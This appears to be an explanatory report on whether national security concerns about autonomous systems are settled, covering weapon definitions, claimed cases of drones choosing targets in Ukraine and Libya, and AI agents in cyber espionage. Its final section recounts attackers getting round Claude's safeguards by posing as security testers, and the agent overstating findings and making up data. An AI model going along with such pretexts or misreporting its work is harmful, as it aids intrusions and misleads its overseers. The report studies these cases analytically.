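# Are national security concerns about autonomous systems settled? What is agreed and what is contested

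## What counts as an autonomous system, and what would it mean to settle the security question?

Autonomous systems are machines and software that carry out consequential tasks without a person directing each step. Armed forces have used simple ones for decades, mostly to shoot down missiles and aircraft. Autonomous weapons became a subject of diplomacy in 2013, when the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus, agreed to discuss them. For about ten years the debate covered only weapons. Since 2023, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, it has widened to the software that militaries use for targeting, planning and intelligence analysis. It has also widened to AI models that act by themselves on computer networks.

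The debate now covers three kinds of system. An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets after a person has switched it on. The standard example is a ship's gun that fires by itself at an incoming missile. A decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or actions, but a person makes the decision. The US military's Project Maven, for instance, uses computer vision to mark objects in drone video and satellite images for human analysts. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a terminal. An agent told to break into a company's network can scan the machines, write a program to exploit a weakness, run it, read the error message and try again, without a person choosing each step.

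### People in, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe human involvement by a person's place in relation to a "loop" of detection, decision and attack. A person in the loop must approve each engagement. A person on the loop can only watch the system and stop it. A person out of the loop activates the system and then has no part in what follows. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly matches the first two terms to the Pentagon's categories of "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" weapons. How much a person on the loop can do depends on the time available. Several minutes is enough to study a target and call off the attack, but three seconds usually is not.

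The same machine can move between these positions. The American company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can carry out a whole mission by itself, and has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. Yet in a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive described a stricter practice in which the operator makes the final decision on each target. Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends on the choice to let it act as well as on its technical capacity. This makes autonomous weapons hard for outsiders to count, because a wreck may show what a drone was able to do without showing which mode its crew used.

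### Three definitions

The most widely quoted definition comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the policy usually known as Directive 3000.09. It counts a weapon system as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The original 2012 version, as quoted at the time by the Federation of American Scientists, used "human operator", but the change makes little difference because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive.

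Most of the difficulty lies in the word "select". The Pentagon contrasts autonomous weapons with semi-autonomous ones, which engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has chosen. A semi-autonomous weapon may still find and track potential targets, rank the chosen ones and time the shot by itself. It may also use terminal guidance, software that steers a drone through the last stretch to its target after the radio link is lost or cut. But a "specific target group" has to be a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks, rather than a class, such as every tank of a certain model. So a munition sent after a tank column that a scout plane has just photographed is semi-autonomous, but it would be autonomous if it were sent to hunt for any tank of that model in the valley.

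Just Security describes a case that this wording does not resolve. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that its scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is uncertain whether the swarm may now search for them one by one, because the commander approved an attack on a formation that no longer exists.

How a weapon is classified largely determines whether it needs extra approval. Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against missiles and other objects. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons as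 such. US diplomats described the "appropriate levels" standard in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level varies with the circumstances.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) promotes international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm. Its definition rests on the same two functions, selecting a target and applying force to it without human intervention. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that, after activation, sensor readings trigger a strike when they fit a "target profile", such as the shape, radar signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where. The weapon need not use AI. Mines meet this definition, as do some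 loitering munitions (drones that circle an area and then dive on a target) and the guns that protect ships from missiles. A weapon does not meet it merely by navigating autonomously or by locking on to a target that someone has already defined. The breadth is intentional. The ICRC (2016) had earlier counted searching, detecting, identifying and tracking as parts of selection, and presented the inclusion of some existing weapons as an advantage of the definition. The Pentagon's directive, by contrast, excludes mines.

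The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts adopted the newest text by consensus on 4 September 2026. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons and ..." that can identify, select and engage a target with lethal results without intervention by a human operator. States meeting in Geneva that November could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*), so the wording has no legal force.

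The current wording differs in several places from the version the group provisionally agreed on in November 2024, which the Congressional Research Service (2025) reproduced. That version covered systems that "identify and/or select" targets. Now a system has to do both, which narrows the category. The earlier version also described an "integrated" combination of weapons and components, and dropping that word may widen the category considerably. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, explains why in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). A weather station may feed data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so a test of functional integration would exclude the station. It is harder to decide which components count if they only have to operate together. In a networked force, one sensor may find a target,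 a program elsewhere may confirm it and the nearest launcher may fire, and the next strike may use a different set. The group's chair maintained that the new phrase means the same as the old one, but Sari doubts this. Although states have agreed on the wording, it is unclear whether they agree on what it covers, and Sari expects the question to return in any future negotiation.

AI agents fit none of the three definitions well. The Pentagon's directive expressly excludes cyberspace capabilities, and the other two texts concern weapons that apply force to a target, which an agent breaking into a network does not usually do. The definitions also do not clearly cover what the company Scale AI has called "agentic warfare", in which agents would plan and carry out several steps of an operation alongside human staff.

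### Autonomy before modern AI

Some weapons of the 1980s and 1990s already meet these definitions, or come close. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun for the last-ditch defence of ships, went into production in 1978 and entered service in 1980. More than twenty other states have since adopted it. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes how Phalanx, once a crew has switched it to automatic, searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and checks whether it has destroyed the target, with no input from the operator during the engagement. The US Army's Patriot, an air-defence missile system that also dates from the 1980s, can likewise detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human. It shot down friendly aircraft in the Iraq war of 2003.

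Operators launch Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition available since the early 1990s, into an area they have marked out in advance. It searches for radar emissions, compares them with a library of known hostile signals and dives on any that match, without anyone confirming the target. The operators choose the kind of target and the search area, and Harpy selects the particular radar. Sari considers this the typical form of autonomous selection. Human staffs and other systems have already decided which kinds of target matter and set the priorities, and the weapon performs only tasks near the end of the process, such as matching an object to a profile. Sari argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the particular person or object under attack, so nobody can fully meet it at the moment of activation. Sari also judges that no fielded weapon runs the entire process from discovery to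 attack, because none carries the computing power or the intelligence picture of a headquarters.

Even Phalanx's classification has been disputed. In 2018 the United Kingdom said that a system such as Phalanx could detect a target from parameters set by its controller, but could not both detect and select one by its own reasoning. By that standard hardly any existing weapon is autonomous, whereas states have had autonomous weapons for more than forty years if matching a target profile counts as selection.

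The older defensive systems have been in use for longer, but that does not make them a good guide to newer ones. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), from the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explains why people find the older systems easier to control. The user sits close by, understands the surroundings and can switch the system off, and the target profile, a projectile in the sky, is simple. Harpy already lacks this close supervision, and a drone that has to recognise vehicles on a road full of civilian traffic would lack both the supervision and the simple target profile.

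### Is targeting software a weapon?

The definitions leave open whether autonomy is a yes-or-no property or a matter of degree, a question that divides people who otherwise share many premises. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon, argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (October 2026) that it is a matter of degree, though people want a yes or a no. They would ask how much discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets, which they say depends on human choices about its use as well as on technology. They also think confusion over the terms has done practical harm. The public break in 2026 between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic was partly about what each side meant by a fully autonomous weapon.

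Horowitz and Kahn also divide a military operation into three stages. Leaders decide to begin it, staffs work out what to strike, and operators use particular weapons against particular targets. Decision-support software belongs to the second stage. It proposes targets and people decide whether to proceed, so it is not a weapon system.

In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande take the opposite view of the software. They argue that autonomy operates both on board the drone and in the "orchestration" software that merges sensor feeds, assigns tasks and may direct thousands of drones at once. In their view, the lethal decision is moving to this software, while officials still look for autonomy in the weapon that explodes. They would therefore extend the term autonomous weapon system to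 "the software that commands one and directs the force", provided that it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. They want the United States to build and field such software faster, with proper evaluation.

The two views differ over cases like the following hypothetical strike. A surveillance drone films a wood. Software combines the video with intercepted radio signals, labels one object as a rocket launcher, moves it to the top of a list and proposes striking it with the nearest loitering munition. An officer reads and approves the proposal. An operator launches the munition. Jamming cuts its radio link over the last kilometre, and terminal guidance steers it into the launcher.

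On Horowitz and Kahn's account, no autonomous weapon system took part. The software gave advice, and the officer selected the target. Because the munition struck a target that a person had chosen, it is semi-autonomous under the directive, no matter how sophisticated its guidance was over the last kilometre.

Bondar and Mande would look first at the software, which found the launcher, ranked it and matched a weapon to it. If the program cannot proceed without the officer's approval, it does not engage targets by itself and strictly falls outside their definition. If someone can switch off the approval requirement, the program meets the definition, because their test is whether it is capable of acting alone. Elsewhere in the paper they go further and would place under the directive any agent within the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That would include the software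 even if it always needed the officer's approval, and would subject it to the Pentagon's rules on testing and accountability for weapons.

The two views differ less if the officer is removed and the software sends its order straight to the munition. No person has then chosen the target, so the munition no longer counts as semi-autonomous. Horowitz and Kahn's reason for keeping the software out of the category, that humans decide before anyone uses a weapon, no longer applies either. The views differ most when a human remains but does very little. Sari agrees with Horowitz and Kahn on the legal point, since decision-support software applies no force and, by definition, at least one human decision stands between its output and an attack. But he adds that automation may in some cases reduce the operator's decision to a confirmation. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output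 without enough checking, makes such confirmation a weaker check than it appears.

Both wide and narrow definitions have problems. A wide one could count maps, databases and much of a headquarters' other equipment as weapons. A narrow one exempts decision-support software from the rules for weapons because a human checks its output, though nobody has established how good that check is. The ICRC notes that a misidentification by an autonomous weapon does harm directly, whereas one by decision-support software does harm indirectly, through the people who rely on it. How much protection the human check gives depends on how often officers reject what the software proposes and whether they are right when they do, which a better definition cannot determine.

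### Four claims in one question

People who call the security question settled may mean that autonomous systems are in use, that their use affects the security of states, that one danger outranks the others, or that one response should come first. Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the next, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

Whether such systems are in use is an empirical question. The evidence includes procurement records, captured hardware, official statements and forensic traces of network intrusions, though manufacturers have reasons to exaggerate and armies have reasons to keep quiet. The answer also depends on the definition, since even a minefield counts as autonomous under the ICRC's, while Phalanx does not under the British reading of 2018.

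The use of an autonomous system does not by itself show an effect on security. Phalanx could have served for decades without altering the balance between any two states. To show an effect, one has to identify a battle that went differently because of autonomy, an attack that the attackers could not have mounted without it, or a change it caused in what a government feared and bought. This requires a comparison with non-autonomous alternatives, because a remotely piloted drone or a competent human hacker might have had the same effect. A weapon could also affect security before anyone fires it, through the reactions of other states. In a security dilemma, the measures one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe and respond in kind.

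Ranking the dangers is even harder. They include accidental war through escalation (an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope, intended or not); failure in use, such as an attack on the wrong people; misuse by criminals, spies or armed groups; loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot promptly stop or correct them; and falling behind a rival. Investigators can count some failures and crimes, but a war that begins by accident may happen once or never, so analysts have to estimate its probability from war games, past crises and expert judgement. They must then weigh frequent small harms against rare enormous ones, and can reach different rankings from the same facts.

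Officials who agreed on how to rank the dangers could still disagree about what to do first. Of two who both feared accidental war most, one might want a treaty and the other more test and evaluation (the trials by which a military establishes what a system does, how reliably, and where it fails). A third might favour faster deployment, on the ground that a visibly weaker state invites attack. Choosing between them requires knowing whether rivals would keep to an agreement, whether trials can reproduce the conditions of war, and how much harm a delay would do, none of which follows from knowing which danger is greatest.

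## How much autonomy is already used in war?

Drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, according to CSIS. People still steer most of these drones by radio, but software that takes over part of the flight has become common, especially on the final approach to the target. Weapons that search for and choose targets by themselves are much rarer, and the public evidence for them is limited to a handful of incidents.

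The 80 percent figure counts missions, so it does not give the drones' share of hits or damage. Still, drones are being built and used in very large numbers. In *The autonomous battlefield and why the U.S. military isn’t ready for it*, Petraeus and Flanagan put Ukraine's output at about 3.5 million drones in 2025 and possibly seven million in 2026, compared with 300,000 to 400,000 a year in the United States. In October 2025, Russia launched about 5,300 long-range Shahed-type drones and 222 missiles at Ukrainian cities.

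Few of these machines are autonomous in the sense that matters here. A basic Shahed flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch, so it needs no pilot, but it makes no choices. Tech Policy Press' *Military AI* warns that people often call such pre-programmed machines "autonomous". Goncharuk (2025) similarly complains in *Chasing True AI Autonomy* that marketers pass off remote control as autonomy. The confusion is real, although Goncharuk runs a company that develops autonomous systems and so has an interest in drawing the line strictly.

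### Why jamming favours autonomy

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft that a pilot steers by watching video from its camera. It depends on two radio signals, one that carries the pilot's commands to the drone and one that carries the video back. Larger drones and guided munitions often also rely on GPS to determine their position.

A jammer cuts the command link by transmitting noise on the same frequency, until the drone's receiver can no longer pick out the pilot's signal. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If the jammer and the pilot's transmitter are equally powerful, then at the drone the noise is stronger than the commands by a factor of

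(distance from drone to pilot ÷ distance from drone to jammer)²

A drone that is 10 kilometres from its pilot and one kilometre from a jammer therefore receives the noise a hundred times more strongly than the commands. At 100 metres from the jammer, the noise is ten thousand times stronger. Troops put jammers on or beside the things they want to protect, so the link is weakest as the drone reaches its target. The formula assumes open air, but hills, trees and buildings also block the signal, and pilots often lose the video in the final seconds because the drone has dropped below the line of sight.

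Most drones that lose their control link crash or drift off course. GPS is no more dependable, because its signals come from satellites about 20,000 kilometres up and are very faint on arrival. Goncharuk notes that devices costing a few dozen dollars can disrupt them. Russian jamming and spoofing (the transmission of false GPS signals) have made Western precision munitions much less effective in Ukraine.

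Crews also counter jamming without autonomy. They change frequencies, relay the signal through a second drone, or fly drones that unspool a fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot affect. Both armies use cable drones in large numbers, but the cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag. Each of these drones also still needs a pilot, and pilots are scarce. A member of a Ukrainian National Guard drone unit whom Goncharuk cites estimated that a beginner needs at least three months to reach a basic level.

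Software on board can replace the lost signals one function at a time.

A drone without GPS can navigate by comparing its camera images with stored pictures of the ground and correcting its course when they differ. This works less well where the ground has few features, and critics doubt that it would work over the Pacific, or in fog, heavy rain or twilight. Goncharuk replies mainly that jamming and the shortage of operators make autonomy necessary anyway, but this does not show that such navigation would work in those conditions.

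Target recognition uses a separate program. Developers train it on many labelled images until it can mark objects in the video as, for example, tanks or trucks. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) reports that Ukraine has trained publicly available AI models on classified battlefield data for this purpose. On a remotely piloted drone, the marks help the pilot, who decides what to attack.

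Terminal guidance takes over at the end of an attack. The pilot finds a vehicle on the screen and marks it. The software then searches each new frame for the same patch of the image and steers towards it. If the link to the pilot fails a second later, the attack continues. A simple tracker of this kind does not need to identify the object, since the pilot has already done so.

A drone that chooses its own target combines these functions without a pilot marking the target. It flies to an area, runs the recognition program on everything in the camera's view, uses some rule to pick one of the matches and passes that match to the tracker. The rest of the attack is the same as with terminal guidance. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, quoted in Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026), describes the new element as the ability to engage "a target that was not predetermined".

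Moving from terminal guidance to machine target choice can therefore take little engineering. If a drone already carries a camera, a computer and a recognition program, a software update may be enough to let the program mark the target instead of the pilot. The military result is quite different, because nobody has looked at the particular vehicle, even briefly, as a person does with terminal guidance.

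The same pressures apply to machines that do not attack anyone. According to Goncharuk, nearly 47 percent of missions by Ukraine's unmanned ground vehicles have involved delivering supplies or evacuating the wounded. Operators steer most of these vehicles remotely, and a vehicle that loses its connection can stop in the open with a wounded person on board.

### Hit rates and crews

The best-known measure of how much onboard guidance helps comes from Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 CSIS report, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The figures usually quoted from it are success rates for FPV strikes of 10 to 20 percent under manual control and 70 to 80 percent with onboard guidance. The table shows how many drones are needed at each rate, assuming that every drone has the same chance of success and that the attempts are independent.

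| Chance that one drone hits | Drones needed for ten hits, on average | Drones needed for a 90 percent chance of hitting one target |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 100 | 22 |
| 20 percent | 50 | 11 |
| 70 percent | about 14 | 2 |
| 80 percent | about 13 | 2 |

So ten hits take 50 to 100 drones without the guidance and 13 or 14 with it. This fits another passage of Bondar's report, quoted by Breaking Defense, which says such systems often need only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Eight or nine drones per hit means a success rate of 11 to 13 percent, near the bottom of the range for manual control.

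The two sets of figures agree, but they come from the same report, so neither confirms the other. The size of the gain is also uncertain. Units that receive the newer drones may have better pilots or attack easier targets, and a rate measured in clear weather or against one kind of jamming may not hold in other conditions. Each drone's chance of success is probably not independent either, because jamming or fog that defeats one drone is likely to defeat the next. But even a much smaller gain would matter. If guidance only raised the rate from 20 to 40 percent, it would still halve the number of drones needed.

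Terminal guidance reduces the number of drones needed per hit more readily than it reduces the size of the crew. CSIS describes a typical strike mission as involving a pilot for each drone, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides on the attack. That comes to three to six people for one FPV drone to hit one target. On the 2025 figures, terminal guidance would raise a crew's hits from one or two in ten missions to seven or eight, but it would not remove any of these jobs, since someone must still find and mark the target. Drones that chose their own targets could remove the need for a pilot or let one person oversee several drones, but the crew would still need the engineer and someone to decide on the launch.

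These crew sizes do not fit well with Petraeus and Flanagan's claim that machines increasingly carry out missions faster than any human can. Their article is partly a forecast, and a person still sets the pace of an attack on most of the front.

Nobody outside the two armies knows how many drones carry onboard guidance, but orders give some idea. *Germany Finances 50,000 US-Ukrainian FPV Drones for Ukraine* (Chiu, 2026) reports that Germany agreed in July 2026 to pay for 50,000 FPV drones from the Ukrainian maker SkyFall, with "autonomous targeting software" by the US firm Auterion. That is a large order, but Ukraine built about as many drones every five days in 2025. Auterion's best-known product of this type steers a drone to a target that the pilot has marked. The phrase "autonomous targeting" could also describe a drone that picks its own target, so the label in a procurement announcement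 is a poor guide to how much the machine decides.

### Delta and the software above the drones

Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. Its commanders use a battle-management system called Delta to track which drones are theirs, where they are and what they have seen. The software combines information from the whole front into one picture and helps staffs assign tasks. Volunteers began it in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas. It now also has tools for keeping drones out of one another's way, telling friend from foe, streaming live video with AI analysis and sending secure messages. It takes in data from reconnaissance drones, commercial satellites, acoustic sensors, allied intelligence and civilians who report sightings through a chatbot.

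Russia is building an equivalent named Svod, and its drone units also use Glaz/Groza, a set of tools developed by civilians. Bondar and Mande consider the nearest American system, Maven, narrower in purpose because it provides intelligence and recommends targets but does not plan missions or manage thousands of drones in real time.

Delta matters to the question of autonomy because much of a strike happens before any drone takes off. Software that detects a vehicle in a video feed and shows it to the nearest drone crew has shaped the choice of target, even though the crew flies the drone by hand. People still decide whether to attack. Bondar and Mande regard this software layer as the more important half of autonomy, but they expect it to make its own decisions, from detection to the choice of weapon, only "eventually".

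Some drones also coordinate with one another. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how*, drawing on a 2025 Wall Street Journal report, describes a night mission in which three Ukrainian drones flew towards a Russian position and decided among themselves when to strike. The position was already known, so the mission is an example of machines sharing a task, but weak evidence of machines choosing what to attack.

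### The claimed cases of machine target choice

To show that no person chose a target, investigators have to rule out both a pilot choosing it during the flight and someone choosing it before launch. A missing antenna rules out the pilot but not a choice before launch, since many cruise missiles also have no link to a pilot and fly to a target that a planner has entered. Stronger evidence would be the drone's software, including the list of objects it was trained to attack, along with its mission file and a log of what it detected and why it picked one object over others, but no public case has all of this.

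In March 2021, a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya's civil war had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition, in 2020. Newshub's *Drones that kill without human input already used in conflicts* (2021) quotes the panel as saying the forces had programmed the drones to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", which the panel summed up as "fire, forget and find".

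Most of this wording would also fit terminal guidance, since a drone that an operator has locked on to a truck needs no connection either. Only the word "find" implies a search, and it describes the weapon's capability rather than any particular attack. It is unclear from the panel's report whether the drones killed anyone in this mode. The Turkish manufacturer, STM, denied in 2021 that the drone could select and attack a target without an operator's command. Settings or logs from a recovered Kargu-2, or testimony from its crew, might resolve the matter, but none has become public. The case shows little more than that a UN body believed such a weapon was in use by 2020.

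**Chasiv Yar, 2024.** A second claim, from the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, surfaced only in June 2026. He said Ukrainian forces had tested ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. By his account, once the drones were in "Terminator mode" they cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says Kyiv has not confirmed the test and probably will not, because its official position is that it does not field weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement.

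The alleged behaviour fits the definitions exactly, but the evidence is one account, given two years after the alleged event by a man who works in the industry, without wreckage or video to support it. An admission that contradicts a government's stated policy carries some weight, though a drone developer also benefits from a reputation for advanced products.

The **V2U** is a Russian attack drone that appeared in 2025. Ukraine's military intelligence agency examined recovered examples and reported that they carried a camera and a small computer built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a module for running AI programs on board a machine. The agency also said the drone could search for and select targets by itself. The recovered hardware is physical evidence, and none has been made public for the Libyan and Chasiv Yar claims. But the same module can run navigation or terminal guidance, so it shows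 only that the drone could carry a target-choosing program. Proving that the drone used one would require the program itself and a record of an attack on something that nobody had marked.

Analysts' statements about Russia's V2U drone have been hard to reconcile, sometimes within a single text. In a paper for CSIS, Bondar and Mande write that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", where "edge" means on board the drone. In the next sentence, they say Russia has come closest, with its "fully autonomous V2U drone". Later, when urging the United States to start experimenting at once, they write that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine".

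The statements are compatible if "end-to-end" sets a higher standard than "fully autonomous". Bondar and Mande's standard requires a drone that receives only a goal, then plans its route, navigates without GPS, finds and identifies the target and decides how to strike it. A drone that flies to an area its crew has drawn on a map and attacks the first vehicle it recognises would not meet that standard, but it would meet the Pentagon's definition. Bondar and Mande do not draw this distinction, and they use the more alarming version where they need to convey urgency. Bondar is more cautious elsewhere. The listing for The AI Policy Podcast's *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar* summarises her report as finding that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system in combat, which is about as strong a claim as the public evidence on the V2U supports.

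She had been more definite about Ukraine in a 2025 interview with Nover (*In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*), where she dismissed the idea that "killer robots" were already at work on the battlefield. If Kokhanovskyy's account is true, her claim was already out of date when she made it.

**Zaporizhzhia, 2026.** The best-documented case is a Russian attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia city on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The drones were Molniyas, cheap fixed-wing aircraft that Russia has used throughout much of the war. Three days earlier, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) had reported that Russia was deploying an autonomous version in the region, with a photograph from the Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov. Because this report predates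 the deaths, it is less likely that Ukrainian officials invented the claim about autonomous drones afterwards.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times investigation of the strike, explains why Ukrainian experts believe the drones acted alone. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Each wreck that investigators opened contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a module that costs a few hundred dollars. According to Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), the module is not on sale in Russia but is available through resale markets.

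The most important evidence came from the module, whose contents were not encrypted. The experts found stored terrain images, which the drone could use to hold its course, and code that they believe shows which kinds of object it had learned to recognise and attack. They infer that an operator sends the drone towards a particular place, such as a petrol station, and that as it approaches, the drone looks for a familiar object there, such as a propane tank, and aims at it. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone exploded near the petrol station, but that alone does not show what it was aiming at.

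This evidence is much stronger than the Libyan evidence because investigators had the machine and read its software. But every finding comes from Ukrainian officials and the experts who worked with them, and Ukraine is a party to the war. Reporters saw and photographed two wrecks with their modules, but the published article did not show the wreck of the drone that killed the three people. An independent laboratory with a copy of the code and the mission file could test both the general claim and the claim about that drone.

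Even if the Ukrainian account is right in every detail, it is debatable whether "fully autonomous" is the right description. A person chose the petrol station. If the drone decided only which tank on that site to hit, a Pentagon lawyer could argue that an operator had selected a specific target and the machine had only refined the aim, which would make the drone semi-autonomous. If the crew gave it a district of the city and told it to attack any propane tank, the machine selected the target under any interpretation. The ICRC's test is easier to meet, and the drone would meet it in both cases, because a match with a target profile triggers the strike. The mission file would show which instructions the drone was given.

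The strike also departed from normal practice, since both armies had previously used machine vision at scale only to lock on to a target that an operator had already chosen, according to Meduza. Ukrainian officials date the Russian tests in Zaporizhzhia to May 2026. Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov says that Ukraine has also been running tests in Russian-annexed Crimea with AI that selects targets independently. Nobody has reported deaths from the Ukrainian tests. Fedorov's statement is hard to reconcile with the official position that Ukraine fields no such weapons, unless testing does not count as fielding.

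### The Iran war

Drones were also widely used in the US war against Iran in 2026, but there is little public information about how autonomous they were. Small Wars Journal mentions AI-assisted targeting in that war and contrasts it with the alleged Ukrainian test. Under current US concepts of operation, a person is meant to make the final decision to attack, but that does not establish what happened in each strike. Petraeus and Flanagan see autonomous warfare emerging in the Middle East "to a lesser degree" than in Ukraine, but they do not name a weapon or an incident.

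The Iran war does show why armies want to send machines. After Iran's forces shot down an American F-15E on the night of 2 April 2026, the rescue of its two crew members involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of people, according to CSIS. If the aircraft had been a drone, no rescue would have been needed. But this is a reason to remove the crew from the aircraft, which a remotely piloted drone does as well as an autonomous one. No incident from Iran so far offers evidence as strong as Zaporizhzhia that a machine chose what to attack.

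### Why outsiders find autonomy hard to verify

An ordinary drone strike leaves a good deal of evidence. The pilot's screen shows the target, the unit often records the video, and the other side may pick up the radio signals. According to Small Wars Journal, a drone that works without a link to an operator may leave no operator log or video feed, which makes it harder to check whether an attack was lawful and easier for an army to deny responsibility. It is also harder to spot, because many warning systems detect drones by their radio signals.

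Much of the remaining evidence is on the drone's own computer, which a successful attack usually destroys, so investigators learn most from drones that fail to explode. In Zaporizhzhia, reporters were able to inspect some that had stayed largely intact. The Russian developers had not encrypted the module, which is a routine precaution. If they had, the experts would have learned only that the drone had a camera, a cheap computer and no antenna, which is roughly what Ukraine had already found in earlier wrecks.

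The number of confirmed cases of machines choosing targets in war is a poor estimate of the true number, and it is not obvious whether it is too high or too low. Armies may have done this more often than anyone has documented, since successful attacks leave the least evidence. But the count could also be too high, because the parties who announce such cases often benefit from them, as a government under attack does when its enemy looks reckless.

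## Are spies, criminals and armed groups already using autonomous systems?

Spies and criminals already use AI agents to break into computer networks. In the campaigns that investigators have described, people choose the targets and the agents carry out most of the intrusion. Armed groups and drug cartels have attacked with drones for about a decade, but in the best-documented cases a pilot steered the drone or someone entered its destination before launch.

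The evidence about AI agents is better than the evidence about drones in one respect. A drone usually destroys its own computer when it hits its target, but an agent running on an AI company's servers leaves a record there of its instructions and actions. Only the company can read that record, so outsiders depend on its account.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

The first detailed account of such a campaign came from Anthropic, because the attackers were using its model, Claude. According to *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful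 intrusions.

The attackers chose the targets and got round Claude's safeguards by posing as security professionals testing defences. Instances of the agent then surveyed the networks, found weaknesses, collected passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. A human operator had to approve three steps: breaking in, using stolen passwords to go further into a network, and the final removal of data. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In another, the agent spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results.

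Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It based the figure on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity, but did not explain how to measure a percentage of an intrusion. In the two examples, the operator accounted for between 1 and 14 percent of the hours but a much larger share of the important decisions, since a person picked every target and approved every break-in. In military terms, the attackers were in the loop. If the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon applied to software of this kind, the agent would not have met it, because it did not select its own targets.

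The agent also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. It reported login details that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check every result, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Other security specialists doubted parts of this account. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that November he did not believe attackers could get AI models to do work that other users could not. The researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other defenders could use to look for the same intruders. Without these or the victims' names, nobody outside could check how many intrusions had succeeded or how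 much the agent had done. Anthropic also corrected its first announcement, which had put the pace at thousands of requests per second. The correct figure was thousands of requests, often several per second.

Microsoft, the security company CrowdStrike and the US government have all since described similar campaigns that used other tools, which makes the general pattern easier to believe. None of them has confirmed the 80 to 90 percent figure. The 2025 case is weak evidence for Anthropic's suggestion that less experienced groups could now mount attacks on this scale, because Anthropic described the group behind it as professional and well resourced.

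### The rise in autumn 2026

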